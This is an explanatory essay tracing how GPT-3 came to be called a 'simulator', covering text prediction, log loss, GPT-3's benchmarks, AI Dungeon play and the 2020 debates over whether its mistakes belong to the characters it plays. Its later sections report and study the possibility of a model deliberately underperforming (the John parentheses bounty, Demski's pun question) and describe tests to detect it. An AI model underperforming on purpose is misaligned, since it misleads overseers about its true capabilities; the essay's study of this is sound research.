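# How GPT-3 came to be described as a simulator, 2019 to 2022

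## Background: text prediction, GPT-3 and the older categories of AI

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. The American laboratory OpenAI built two large language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both could write fluent stories, articles and dialogue, although OpenAI had trained them only to predict text. Some of the people who used these models extensively came to think that they did not fit the usual descriptions of artificial intelligence as a system that pursues a goal, obeys orders or answers questions. By September 2022 they were using the word "simulator" to mean a network that has no goals of its own but produces temporary characters, some of which have goals.

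### From prediction to generation

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 90%, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The network outputs only these probabilities, so a separate, small sampling program is needed to generate text. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats. The text a person supplies at the start is called the prompt, and the text this loop produces is called a rollout.

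Janus's essay *Simulators* (2022), which gave the new description its name, traces the method of generating text by repeatedly predicting what comes next to Claude Shannon. In 1951 Shannon estimated the probability of the next letter from counts of short letter sequences, then used those estimates to produce text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy did much the same with a neural network and produced imitation Shakespeare, with plausible speakers but lines that meant very little. GPT-2 and GPT-3 generate text in the same way, with far better predictions.

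Whoever runs the loop can also change the probabilities before each draw, usually by setting the temperature, T. The sampling program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two possible continuations have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 shifts them to about 84% and 16%, while a temperature of 2 shifts them to about 60% and 40%. As T approaches zero, the program picks the more likely continuation every time. The same network with the same prompt can therefore look erratic or monotonous depending on the temperature, which is set outside the network.

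### Log loss and the fallible writer

To train such a network, developers have it predict each token in a very large body of existing text from the tokens before it, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to lower its log loss. The log loss on a single token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% on the right token gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.693 nats and 1% gives 4.605. *Simulators* stresses that GPT never generates text during training or otherwise influences its own prompts, so its predictions cannot change what comes next.

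This way of scoring has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the training text includes a writer who answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and suppose nothing in the text shows which questions the writer will get wrong. If the network gives probability *q* to the correct answer and the rest to the wrong one, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\,\ln q - 0.3\,\ln(1-q)$$

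| Probability given to the correct answer | Loss when the writer is right | Loss when the writer is wrong | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The expected loss is lowest at exactly *q* = 0.7. (Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), and the same working yields *q* = *p* for any true rate *p*.) An overconfident predictor that puts 99% on the outcome that occurs 70% of the time has about twice the expected loss of one that puts 50% on each outcome.

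A good predictor of a fallible writer has to reproduce the writer's errors at their true rate, even if it encodes the correct answer to every one of these questions. It minimizes its loss by putting 70% of its probability on the correct answer and dividing the other 30% among the mistakes in the proportions in which this writer makes them. Sampled at temperature 1, it will then give wrong answers 30% of the time.

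The "true rate" here is the rate given everything earlier in the text. The best prediction rises above 70% if the preceding page reads like a specialist's work, and falls below it if the page already contains two blunders. The arithmetic also describes an ideal predictor, and no trained network is ideal. A real network makes further mistakes because it lacks knowledge, and a single wrong answer does not show whether missing knowledge caused it.

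### GPT-2, GPT-3 and who could use them

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on text from eight million web pages, collected by following upvoted links on the forum Reddit. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model as "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it continues. The announcement also reported that about half the attempts on familiar topics, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, came out reasonable, that fewer did on technical topics, and that some samples described fires burning under water. The published samples did not represent the model's full range of output, because OpenAI's researchers picked them by hand from text generated with top-k truncation, a setting that discards all but the *k* most probable tokens at each step.

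OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it was concerned about misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and later one with 774 million. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November. OpenAI published the weights along with the code, so anyone with suitable hardware could then run GPT-2 and sample from it as they liked.

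GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they kept nearly the same design and mainly made everything larger. They trained the network on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from filtered web pages, 22% from an expanded version of GPT-2's collection of linked web pages, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia. The network can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so in a long session the earliest text eventually stops affecting the predictions.

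This time the public did not get the model's weights. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of an API, a service that lets other people's programs send text to the model over the internet and receive a continuation. People had to request access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the beta was to be free for two months. OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping the model on its own machines: revenue, the cost of running such a large model, and the ability to cut off users who abused it. By September, its academic research programme had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted a very limited number. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) dropped it for developers in supported countries. Until then, most people with first-hand knowledge of GPT-3 were those OpenAI had admitted, and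 they learned about it by typing text and reading the continuations.

GPT-3's users were at first typing into a base model, which is trained to predict text and given no further training to behave as an assistant. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalling how language models behaved in early 2022, gives the example of a plain command to write a poem about trees, which the model bungled. A base model treats such a command as the opening of a document, and on the web a line like that may well be followed by something other than a poem. Fine-tuning continues to adjust a base model's weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Over the year to November 2021, OpenAI added an "Instruct" series that followed instructions better, and after that "GPT-3" could refer to either kind of model. Reports from 2020 are mostly about the base model.

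### What the GPT-3 paper tested

Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a large enough network could do a new task from the prompt alone, without fine-tuning. They compared three kinds of prompt, none of which changes the network's weights. A few-shot prompt shows several solved examples, usually between ten and a hundred, and then the question. A one-shot prompt shows a single example, and a zero-shot prompt only describes the task in words.

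Question answering is the simplest example of the method. The researchers tested the network on three collections of factual questions without giving it any reference material. For each test question, they listed solved examples drawn at random from the same collection, added the new question and let the network continue the text. The last column of the table is for T5, an earlier model with 11 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned for question answering.

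| Percentage correct | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |

On WebQuestions, in the middle row, GPT-3's score nearly triples between the zero-shot prompt and the few-shot one, though the network and the questions are the same. A few dozen solved examples can hardly have supplied the missing facts, so a low score without examples was poor evidence that the network lacked the answers. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of the training data, and that the examples let the network adapt. They leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

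The team generated free-form answers with beam search rather than random sampling, which matters when comparing these scores with the earlier example of the fallible writer. Beam search, as used here, keeps the four most promising partial continuations at each step and so ends up near the most probable answer. If a model perfectly predicted the writer who is right 70% of the time, and there were only two possible answers, beam search would always return the correct one, while sampling at temperature 1 would return the wrong one 30% of the time.

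The paper covers more than two dozen datasets, along with translation, three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and using an invented word in a sentence. Results were uneven, and on some tasks that require comparing two sentences GPT-3 did little better than chance. The team also noticed informally that it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. They asked people to tell its news articles from human ones, which was often difficult, but most of the tests required a short output with a known right answer. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had early access to GPT-3 and used it largely for poetry and parody, complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the benchmark graphs didn't give a good sense of what working with it was like, and told readers to read samples.

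### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

Writers on the risks of AI had sorted hypothetical machines into kinds well before GPT-3. They used "agent" for a system that chooses its actions for their effect on a goal. The tenth chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. Bostrom calls a machine that acts freely in the world, in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives, a "sovereign", though later writers often say "agent". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the first part of the chapter. To deal with global warming, a sovereign would choose and carry out its own plan, a genie would write to the coal industry if ordered to, and an oracle would explain what might work.

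The fourth word, tool, became prominent through Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he wrote a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on AI risk, and part of it circulated as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. *Objection 2* defines tool and agent by two short sets of instructions, both of which start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool only displays the calculation to a person in a helpful form. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver may ignore. Karnofsky distinguished the tool from the oracle of the existing literature, which he took to be an agent locked in a box, with wants of its own that its builders hoped to contain. Bostrom's looser definition lets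 an oracle be either a goal-directed agent confined to answering or a tool with no goals, so the two sets of terms overlap.

Karnofsky complained that the Institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, had argued in an earlier essay that even a question-answering machine needs goals, because it must decide which lines of thought are worth pursuing. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he reclassified the proposed tool as a kind of planning oracle. The assumption persisted after this exchange, and Drexler (2019) wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of the subject had typically posited a rational agent directed by a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

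There were decent reasons to expect AI to take the form of agents. In the 2010s many of the people who hoped to build general AI, including those at OpenAI, were betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards whatever actions earn more of it. That method is well suited to producing agents. Agents also seemed likely to be useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argued that systems able to act and learn for themselves would be more intelligent and more valuable than tools that wait for human approval, so people would build them regardless. *Simulators* adds a reason for paying attention to agents more than for predicting them, which is that they were the worrying case in theory, because almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

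GPT-3 was trained differently, without actions or rewards. Brown and colleagues, who developed it, listed this among the limitations of their approach. They wrote that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions", and they named fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as a promising next step.

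## AI Dungeon: learning how a language model behaves by playing a text game

In the summer of 2020, most people who wanted to try GPT-3 had no access to OpenAI's API. They could use a version of the model through AI Dungeon, an online text game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Players soon used the game for purposes other than dungeon adventures. Janus, the pseudonymous author of *Simulators*, began using GPT-3 there.

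### From a hackathon to a million players

Nick Walton, a student in a deep learning lab at Brigham Young University in Utah, had the idea for the game at a hackathon in March 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player, the dungeon master, describes the scene and decides the outcome of what the other players attempt. Walton wanted a program to do this job, and he built one using the smallest version of GPT-2.

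According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), Walton wrote the first couple of sentences and the action verbs by hand, and the model generated the rest, including the actions a player could choose from. The stories barely held together. In a session reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, one menu option was "You attack me with a slice of bread". Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that a couple of thousand people had played this version after he released it in May.

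OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, and on 5 December Walton published a rebuilt game, AI Dungeon 2, which had no menu. According to the release post (AI Dungeon, 2019), players could take any action they could express in language. About 100,000 people played in the first week. Each session downloaded the five-gigabyte model, so the bandwidth bill passed $20,000 within days. Walton took the game offline until fans arranged another way to distribute the files. He then founded the company Latitude with his brother Alan. The game had a million players by February 2020 and 1.5 million by June.

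The GPT-3 version, Dragon, came out for paying subscribers in mid-July 2020. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) gave the price as $10 a month, and new subscribers got a free week. Walton told the magazine that during testing, players could tell very clearly when Latitude had switched them to GPT-3. One player, Sotala, wrote in *GPT-3 space opera* (2020) that he had found the older game amusing but "very quickly incoherent". When he typed random things into Dragon, the response fit perfectly much of the time. He found this scary in a way that reading other people's transcripts had not been.

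### How a turn works

Before players used GPT-2 in the game, Walton fine-tuned it on about 30 megabytes of text from ChooseYourStory, a website where people publish branching adventures. Latitude later fine-tuned Dragon on data from the game. This training made the models more likely to produce second-person adventure prose, whatever the player typed.

A game starts from an opening that a person wrote. In one, you are Ragnar, a wizard who has reached a ruin looking for a powerful book. The opening ends as you look around and see that the book is there, "but...", and the model continues from that word.

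The player can reply in several ways. A "do" input becomes a second-person sentence, so "search for another book" enters the story as "You search for another book". A "say" input becomes a line of speech, and a "story" input enters as narration, as typed. The choice affects which events the player writes and which the model generates. In a session that 50 Years of Text Games reproduces, the player used "do" to see whether Ragnar could fly, and the model wrote that he fell, tried again and succeeded. The game rolled no dice and looked up no rule about magic. If the player had used "story" to write that Ragnar flew, his flight would already have been part of the text for the model to continue.

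Next, the program assembles the text to send to the model. The news item *Here Be Dragons* reported that the GPT-2 game sent the opening plus the player's previous ten prompts. A later version sent the last eight exchanges. Dragon used only about the last 1,000 tokens, roughly half of what GPT-3 can take in. Characters could change sex mid-scene once the words that established it had dropped out of the text.

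Players could work around this with notes, short statements that the program inserted into every request. When people played as a unicorn, for example, the model kept treating "you" as a human, but it did better once the notes said that "you" were a unicorn. Notes leave less room for the story, though. If they fill 200 tokens of a 1,000-token window, 800 remain, or about 600 words.

Finally, the program tidies the model's output. Walton cut off unfinished sentences, for example, and penalised words that the model had already used, because GPT-2 tended to repeat itself. The player can accept the result, edit it, undo it or ask for another. A retry leaves the text and the weights unchanged and draws again from the same probabilities. In the Ragnar session, the first continuation had him feeling weak and tired, and a retry had him stronger and more energetic than ever before. An edit changes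 the text used for every later prediction, and the network processes an edited sentence just as it processes one that it generated.

Unlike an ordinary adventure game, this loop keeps no list of rooms, possessions or injuries. 50 Years of Text Games concluded that nothing was "simulated in the traditional sense". Walton, however, told Harris that a language model learns "a model of the world", which lets it predict that a person who gets stabbed might die. Both can be right, because the program stores no number for Ragnar's health, yet after a sentence in which someone stabs him, the weights make a sentence about his death more probable. The current state of the world is the text in the window and whatever the network can infer from it.

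### Why the game worked as an informal laboratory

Most tests in the GPT-3 paper required one short answer, but a game could last hundreds of actions, with each reply becoming part of the next prompt. When Walton announced Dragon on the AI Dungeon blog, he described a long session in which he found the book he was looking for and could read whole sections. As he read, the model made up a system of magic and a theory of why it worked. He admitted the sample might be "slightly cherry picked" but said this level of coherence was normal.

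Players could also replace the opening with their own text. In the game, they used this to interview Mahatma Gandhi, talk to a psychologist and give the AI itself therapy. The writer Janelle Shane played a dragon that ate the moon. The network had been trained on millions of web pages before Walton's adventure stories, and a sentence or two of description was often enough to make it continue in a quite different style.

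A player can run something close to an experiment by changing one sentence, leaving the rest alone, and retrying several times to see what difference the sentence makes. Most players were less systematic than that, but they got a lot of practice. The scholarly essay *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* observes that players have to come back to the game repeatedly to learn how to get a satisfying experience out of it. Through this repetition, they mostly learned how the text so far affects the text that follows.

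### An ally, an enemy and a narrator

One Dragon session in 50 Years of Text Games starts at a locked door. The player knocks, and a voice asks what they want with the book of essence. When the player claims to be a humble seeker of knowledge, the voice says it guards the library and that the player must win a game of chess before trying to take the book.

Suppose the player now uses a "story" input to add Mara, a thief who hates the guard and wants the player to have the book. (Mara is invented for this report, but a player could add her with the game's ordinary controls.) The same network then produces the scene's enemy, ally and narrator.

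The model's weights stay the same throughout the game, but its predictions change with the text. If the text ends with "The guard studies the board and says", a good prediction is something that hinders the player, because the guard has just turned against them. If it ends with "Mara leans over and whispers", a good prediction is a useful chess move. After Mara's closing quotation mark, the next sentence will probably be narration that helps neither side, perhaps that a candle has gone out.

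The guard's goal depends at least in part on the text. The player can check this by editing his speech so that he has waited years for someone to take the book away, and then retrying. The new guard will probably hand it over. Mara's goal depends on the text in the same way. The same weights produce both the guard's obstruction and Mara's help, so neither can be a fixed goal of the network. The weights have to supply a more general ability to predict how a person with a given aim would behave. GPT-2 was not very good at this. *Here Be Dragons* mentions roadside bandits who handed over their sword to a squire simply because he asked.

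The network could still have some other goal that both characters serve, such as keeping the story exciting. The library scene can't rule that out, because adventure stories are full of obstacles, and a network that merely predicts them will produce obstacles too. A duller text, such as half a shopping list, would be a better test. A network that predicts text should continue with groceries, while one with the goal of excitement should eventually add something like a dragon. But AI Dungeon was a bad place to run this test because Latitude had fine-tuned the model on adventures, so a dragon might only be a result of the fine-tuning.

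The player also has goals, and can steer the story toward them by retrying. If a player retries until Mara's advice wins the game, anyone who reads the transcript will take Mara for a strong chess player.

### What stood between the player and GPT-3

On 2 August 2020, after seeing a number of people judge GPT-3 by his game, Walton (2020) wrote on Twitter that it was a "poor test" of the model's general abilities. Latitude had fine-tuned the model, chosen settings to suit a game, disabled certain tokens and shortened the context. When players wrote their own opening, the program also used GPT-2 to extend it before their first action, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API.

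Walton added that this affected an extremely small number of requests and that basically the whole game ran on GPT-3. That is true of ordinary play, but people testing the model were especially likely to write their own openings. If they pasted in a question and read only the first reply, they were judging GPT-3 by an answer that GPT-2 had written.

Players could also easily use the wrong model. The blogger behind Zappable's *GPT-3* (2020) tried Turing-test-style questions, was not so impressed and said so on Reddit, but the game had been running its default, a hybrid of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dragon had to be selected separately. Latitude's *What is Dragon?*, a help page from after this period, describes Dragon as a 17-billion-parameter model from another company, AI21, so an undated Dragon transcript may not come from GPT-3.

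Because of random sampling, one wrong answer in AI Dungeon was also weak evidence of what the model could have produced. Players saw one sample at a time, at settings Latitude had picked for storytelling. Some API users could have the model produce several answers and then rank them, which often turned up the right answer to a tricky question, but a commenter in the 2020 online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* doubted that AI Dungeon offered this.

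The players' own choices had the opposite effect, and probably a stronger one. The opening post of *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* listed the ways people were fooling themselves. They retried until they got a good reply, trimmed off the bad parts and shared the interesting transcripts, and then readers passed on the best of those. Retrying alone can make a large difference. If half of a model's continuations make sense, the chance of ten sensible ones in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But a player who retries every bad one needs only twenty generations on average to get the same ten-turn transcript, which doesn't show the discarded ones.

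Fewer than half of the outputs may have been good. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern Branwen estimated that models like GPT-3 gave about one good output in 20 ("best of 20"), with the other nineteen ranging from "meh" to "atrocious". At that rate, ten good turns would take about 200 generations. Few players were that patient, so most saw worse stories than the ones that circulated.

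The game did not save discarded versions, so even an honest player could not publish the full record. One participant in the discussion had started to mark every retry, describe the range of outputs and include some failures. Another suggested rewording a prompt several times, because two openings that mean the same thing to a person may lead the model to quite different stories. A third complained that critics, by contrast, tended to share bad samples, which poor prompts and settings can produce in any quantity.

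For these reasons, the game is nearly useless for measuring how often GPT-3 gets something right, and a failure in the game is weak evidence that GPT-3 would fail elsewhere. A success is stronger evidence of what GPT-3 can do, provided the player did not write the clever part. The observation about the guard and Mara still holds, because it requires only that one set of weights can produce characters with opposed aims, and fine-tuning and retries don't affect that. The game can't show whether GPT-3 without the extra training tended to produce particular characters or plots.

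### The content filter of 2021

In April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter to stop players from generating sexual stories about children. It often flagged innocent text, such as "eight-year-old laptop", and the process allowed a human moderator to read private stories. Many players were furious and left hostile reviews. Looking back after a year of GPT-3, Branwen linked the trouble to the moderation OpenAI required of companies using its API and to the cost of running the model.

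The filter made it even harder to study GPT-3 through the game. If a story stopped at some subject, the cause could now be Latitude's filter rather than the model's predictions, and players could not easily tell which because the filter also misfired on ordinary phrases. People also had reason to avoid personal or disturbing material once a stranger might read it. Those who wanted to avoid the filter could run an open model such as GPT-Neo at home, but it was much weaker than GPT-3. The filter did not affect the sessions of summer 2020, which took place before it was introduced.

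### From the game to *Simulators*

According to a former housemate, Janus was an amateur optics researcher until the summer of 2020, when an old school friend introduced them to GPT-3. They first used it through AI Dungeon, later got access to the API, and spent hundreds of hours with the model in total. By 2022 Janus was working at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where they wrote *Simulators*.

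The essay confirms the general outline. Janus describes most of their experience with GPT-3 as simulating open-ended processes that stayed continuous for up to hundreds of pages, which is much more like a long game than a benchmark. They also deny choosing the term deliberately: "Hours of GPT gameplay and the word fell naturally out". The passage doesn't name AI Dungeon, and "gameplay" may well include later sessions through the API, so it is uncertain how much of the idea came from the game itself.

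Others used similar words. Branwen wrote in the same piece that at its best an AI Dungeon game "really feels like simulating an entire world". This wording is weak evidence for the theory, because people have long described games as simulations.

Janus's own stories went further and had characters notice their situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* quotes one in which Harry Potter realizes that the universe around him is being created as he reads a magical page. The post attributes this apparent self-awareness to a "rigged demo". Janus wrote the story with Loom, a tool that shows alternative continuations as branches, and chose which ones to continue.

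## Whose mistake is it? The argument that errors belong to the character

The guard and Mara in the library scene have opposite aims, although one network writes both of them. Characters can also differ in what they know. If a player asks a drunk in a tavern for the square root of 961, a realistic continuation is a wrong number or a rude remark, even if the same network would have had a mathematician answer 31. In July 2020, several people following GPT-3 applied this thought to the model's mistakes in general. Their argument went roughly like this:

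1. Developers train a language model to continue text the way the text really continued.
2. The people who speak in that text are often wrong, and the words around them give clues to how often.
3. A model that predicts well will therefore produce a wrong answer when the speaker would probably have given one.
4. So a wrong answer may show what the speaker would say, and not what the model can work out.

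The first three steps are hard to dispute, given the earlier calculation for a fallible writer. The fourth step only adds a second possible explanation for a mistake, besides inability. It doesn't show how often that explanation is correct.

### Three explanations that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that GPT-3 "could have" got a question right may mean one of three things. The prompt may have failed to call up an ability the model has, perhaps simply because it was confusing, with no character involved. The model may have been playing a character who lacks the ability, and gone straight to the kind of wrong answer such a person gives. Or the model may have worked out the right answer and then changed it to suit the character. This last possibility worried people most, because the network would contain the correct answer while producing the wrong one.

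Gwern Branwen (2020) was mainly concerned with bad prompts. On 17 July he reminded GPT-3 users on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* makes the same point. A single success shows that some prompt gets the right answer, but a tester would have to try every prompt to show that none does.

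The success must be one that luck could not easily produce. One AI Dungeon player asked how many cookies are on four plates with two on each, and tried 20 times before getting "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." A model that guessed numbers from one to ten at random would have an 88% chance of guessing eight at least once in 20 tries.

Nine days before the tweet, Abram Demski (2020) had raised the more worrying possibility in *How "honest" is GPT-3?*, that GPT-3 might fail on purpose, in imitation of common human failures. GPT-3 had told Branwen some terrible cat puns and then explained them just as badly. Demski thought it might understand puns well and be explaining them badly on purpose. It might also be using the same poor understanding for both tasks, or have no understanding that the two tasks shared. He guessed the last of these, and suggested asking GPT-3 to explain puns that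 other people had written.

Branwen tried this the same day. His prompt contained three jokes with good explanations, followed by new jokes for GPT-3 to explain. One was "What did one melon say to the other? Cantaloupe", which depends on "can't elope". GPT-3 explained that the puns were on "cantaloupe" and "cantaloupes". Most of its other explanations made no more sense. The prompt presented the answers as a student's, but this student had just explained three puns well, so the realistic continuation was another good explanation. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 doesn't understand puns, probably because it reads text as tokens, which obscure how words are spelled and sound. So although samples can't prove under his rule that an ability is absent, he was willing to infer that it was when the prompt was good and the failures kept coming.

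### John and the $1,000 bounty

The best-known dispute began with an AI Dungeon session played by Arthur Breitman. A character called John was supposed to learn to recognise balanced parentheses, in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one later. For example, "( ) ( )" is balanced and "( ) (" is not. John kept getting it wrong, and a character called Eugene kept telling him so.

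Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this might be the first case of an AI "pretending to be stupider than it is". He allowed that GPT-3 might be unable to recognise balanced parentheses, or might need a different prompt. But it might also have found the pattern internally and still written John getting it wrong. He cautioned that GPT-3 might not have been trying its hardest to make John smart, since anyone who had read John's lines up to that point would have predicted that he would fail again. Yudkowsky was most scared that nobody could tell which of these had happened.

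He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could say definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" underperformed in that particular session, and he expected the money to go unclaimed. He excluded an answer that only showed GPT-3 could not learn such parentheses under many other prompts, because that would settle the question in a less interesting way. He also urged the company to record inputs and random seeds so that it could reproduce any run exactly.

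The AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Rohin Shah were unimpressed. Barnes replied that GPT-3 imitates text on the internet, so it will say something dumb if the prompt suggests a passage where someone does, and she asked whether she was missing something. Shah similarly wrote that GPT-3 sometimes acting dumber than it could be was "so blatantly the thing you'd expect to happen". He also gave a 99% probability that OpenAI could not look at the weights and tell whether the model had an ability that it had not used. Yudkowsky agreed with him about that, but they disagreed about whether John's failure was surprising.

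Others objected to the word "pretending". One participant pointed out that if GPT-3 were playing dumb, it would be choosing a less likely continuation to serve some other goal. John's wrong answers may have been the most likely continuation, in which case the model was doing what OpenAI had trained it to do. Breitman himself wrote that GPT-3 had not pretended. He expected it to define a monotreme correctly if the prompt announced a definition, but in a role-play it would predict that a stoner friend doesn't know.

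A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a hidden ability, is that GPT-3 may have got the first few strings wrong because it had not understood them, and then continued the pattern "Eugene tells John he is incorrect" because it was easier than the rule about parentheses. Experiments outside the game gave some support to both sides. One person found a prompt with which GPT-3 classified four short strings correctly at the first attempt, which would happen one time in 16 by random guessing. Another, using OpenAI's API, found that it was very bad with parentheses on their own but could repair them in nested expressions such as f(f(f(x))). GPT-3 may well have had some ability with short strings, but that is weak evidence that it could classify the strings John faced.

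In another AI Dungeon transcript from the same discussion, a character named Holo is asked for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1 and hopefully guesses 19. Her face drops when she reads the correct answer, 20, on a screen. The same rollout contains both her mistake and the right answer, so the model could evidently produce 20. But it may not have had that answer available when it wrote 19. By the time it wrote 20, the text already contained Holo's near miss, and a story in which she loses needs a different number close to hers. One participant asked what tools it would take to find out how GPT-3 had arrived at the two numbers, and nobody had them.

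### A mathematician, a calculator and a Python console

One AI Dungeon player looked for a character cleverer than John, seeking out ones who were good at maths and offering characters $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses. They still acted "pretty stupid", and the story often described the answer on the blackboard as correct without showing it. A calculator that was supposed to print BALANCED or UNBALANCED seemed more reliable at first, but it then classed the parentheses in (A-B)^2 as unbalanced. A Python console, which runs typed commands in that programming language, imitated basic syntax and a simple loop, but with many errors. It could not determine whether programs with unbalanced parentheses should run.

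Finally, the player had a mathematician write out examples of balanced parentheses. The model started producing an endless row of opening parentheses, because each one made another more probable. The player then had the mathematician interrupt himself to call this ridiculous. The model copied the interruptions for a while, then went back to repeating opening parentheses.

The player took all this as evidence against the role-playing account, and the reasoning about the console is good. Real Python reports unbalanced parentheses every time, so an accurate portrayal of Python should too. The argument's second step, that speakers are often wrong, can't explain the error here. The endless row is also hard to attribute to a character, since hardly any mathematician would write it.

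There are two reasons to be cautious, though. The player mentions the premium version of the game only for the final test, so the weaker default model may have written the earlier failures. And in adventure stories like those Latitude used for fine-tuning, gadgets are quite likely to malfunction.

The player preferred the explanation that the model "is doing something closer to auto-complete". Barnes and Shah would probably have agreed, since they also started from text prediction. The remaining dispute was over how much the network could work out while predicting.

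### The expert and the novice

Another participant proposed a cleaner test, which was to write one prompt that suggests a smart speaker and one that suggests a dumb speaker, add the same question to each, and compare the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to the right and wrong answers. Reading the probabilities directly removes the luck of sampling. Repeating the test with harder questions would show where GPT-3's ability ends.

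Suppose that an expert answers a certain kind of question correctly 95% of the time and a novice 20%, and that the prompt leaves the model uncertain which of them is speaking. If *w* is the probability of an expert, a good predictor gives the right answer this much probability:

$$A = 0.95\,w + 0.20\,(1-w)$$

Suppose a second model lacks the ability. It can still imitate an expert's tone, and perhaps its "expert" guesses right 22% of the time instead of 20%.

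| Probability that the speaker is an expert | Accuracy if the model has the ability | Accuracy if the model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 21.8% |

The capable model gets more than half of the questions wrong with the vaguer prompt, but its score more than doubles when the prompt describes the speaker better. The other model scores about 20% whichever speaker the prompt describes.

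The same arithmetic suggests how a character like John could get stuck. If the speaker has a 30% chance of being an expert and the first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 0.015/0.575, or about 2.6%, because experts rarely make mistakes. The expected accuracy on the next question then falls from 42.5% to 22%. If the first answer is right, the chance of an expert rises to 67% and the expected accuracy to 70%. One participant in the bounty discussion offered to bet at 3:1 that John would do better if the text first showed him answering another question correctly. This calculation predicts the same improvement, provided the model has the ability to begin with.

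Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the general form of this calculation:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here *u* is the next utterance, *c* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the speaker's state, including beliefs and goals. The formula describes human text, and a base model's output should approach it as the model's predictions improve. The researchers compared seven open base models with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. Human replies were about as predictable to the base models as their own output, but much less predictable to the instruction-trained versions. This supports the mixture as a description of base models' output. It doesn't show that the network first selects a speaker and then generates a reply, because any accurate predictor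 of a mixed population would match the formula.

The test also needs controls, because details that have nothing to do with knowledge can change a score. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine instruction-trained models various identities across 27 tasks. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. If a novice prompt lowers a model's score by 20 points, the tester should check that merely giving the model a name doesn't lower it as much.

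### Does the model find the right answer first?

A higher score for the expert doesn't show whether the model, when playing the novice, computes the correct answer and then changes it or never computes it at all. Another suggestion from the bounty discussion, which comes closer to showing this, was to prompt the model to get true-or-false questions wrong and see whether it does so far more often than chance. Someone guessing would get about half of them right, and would miss 20 in a row only about one time in a million, so a model that missed 20 in a row would almost certainly be using information about the truth.

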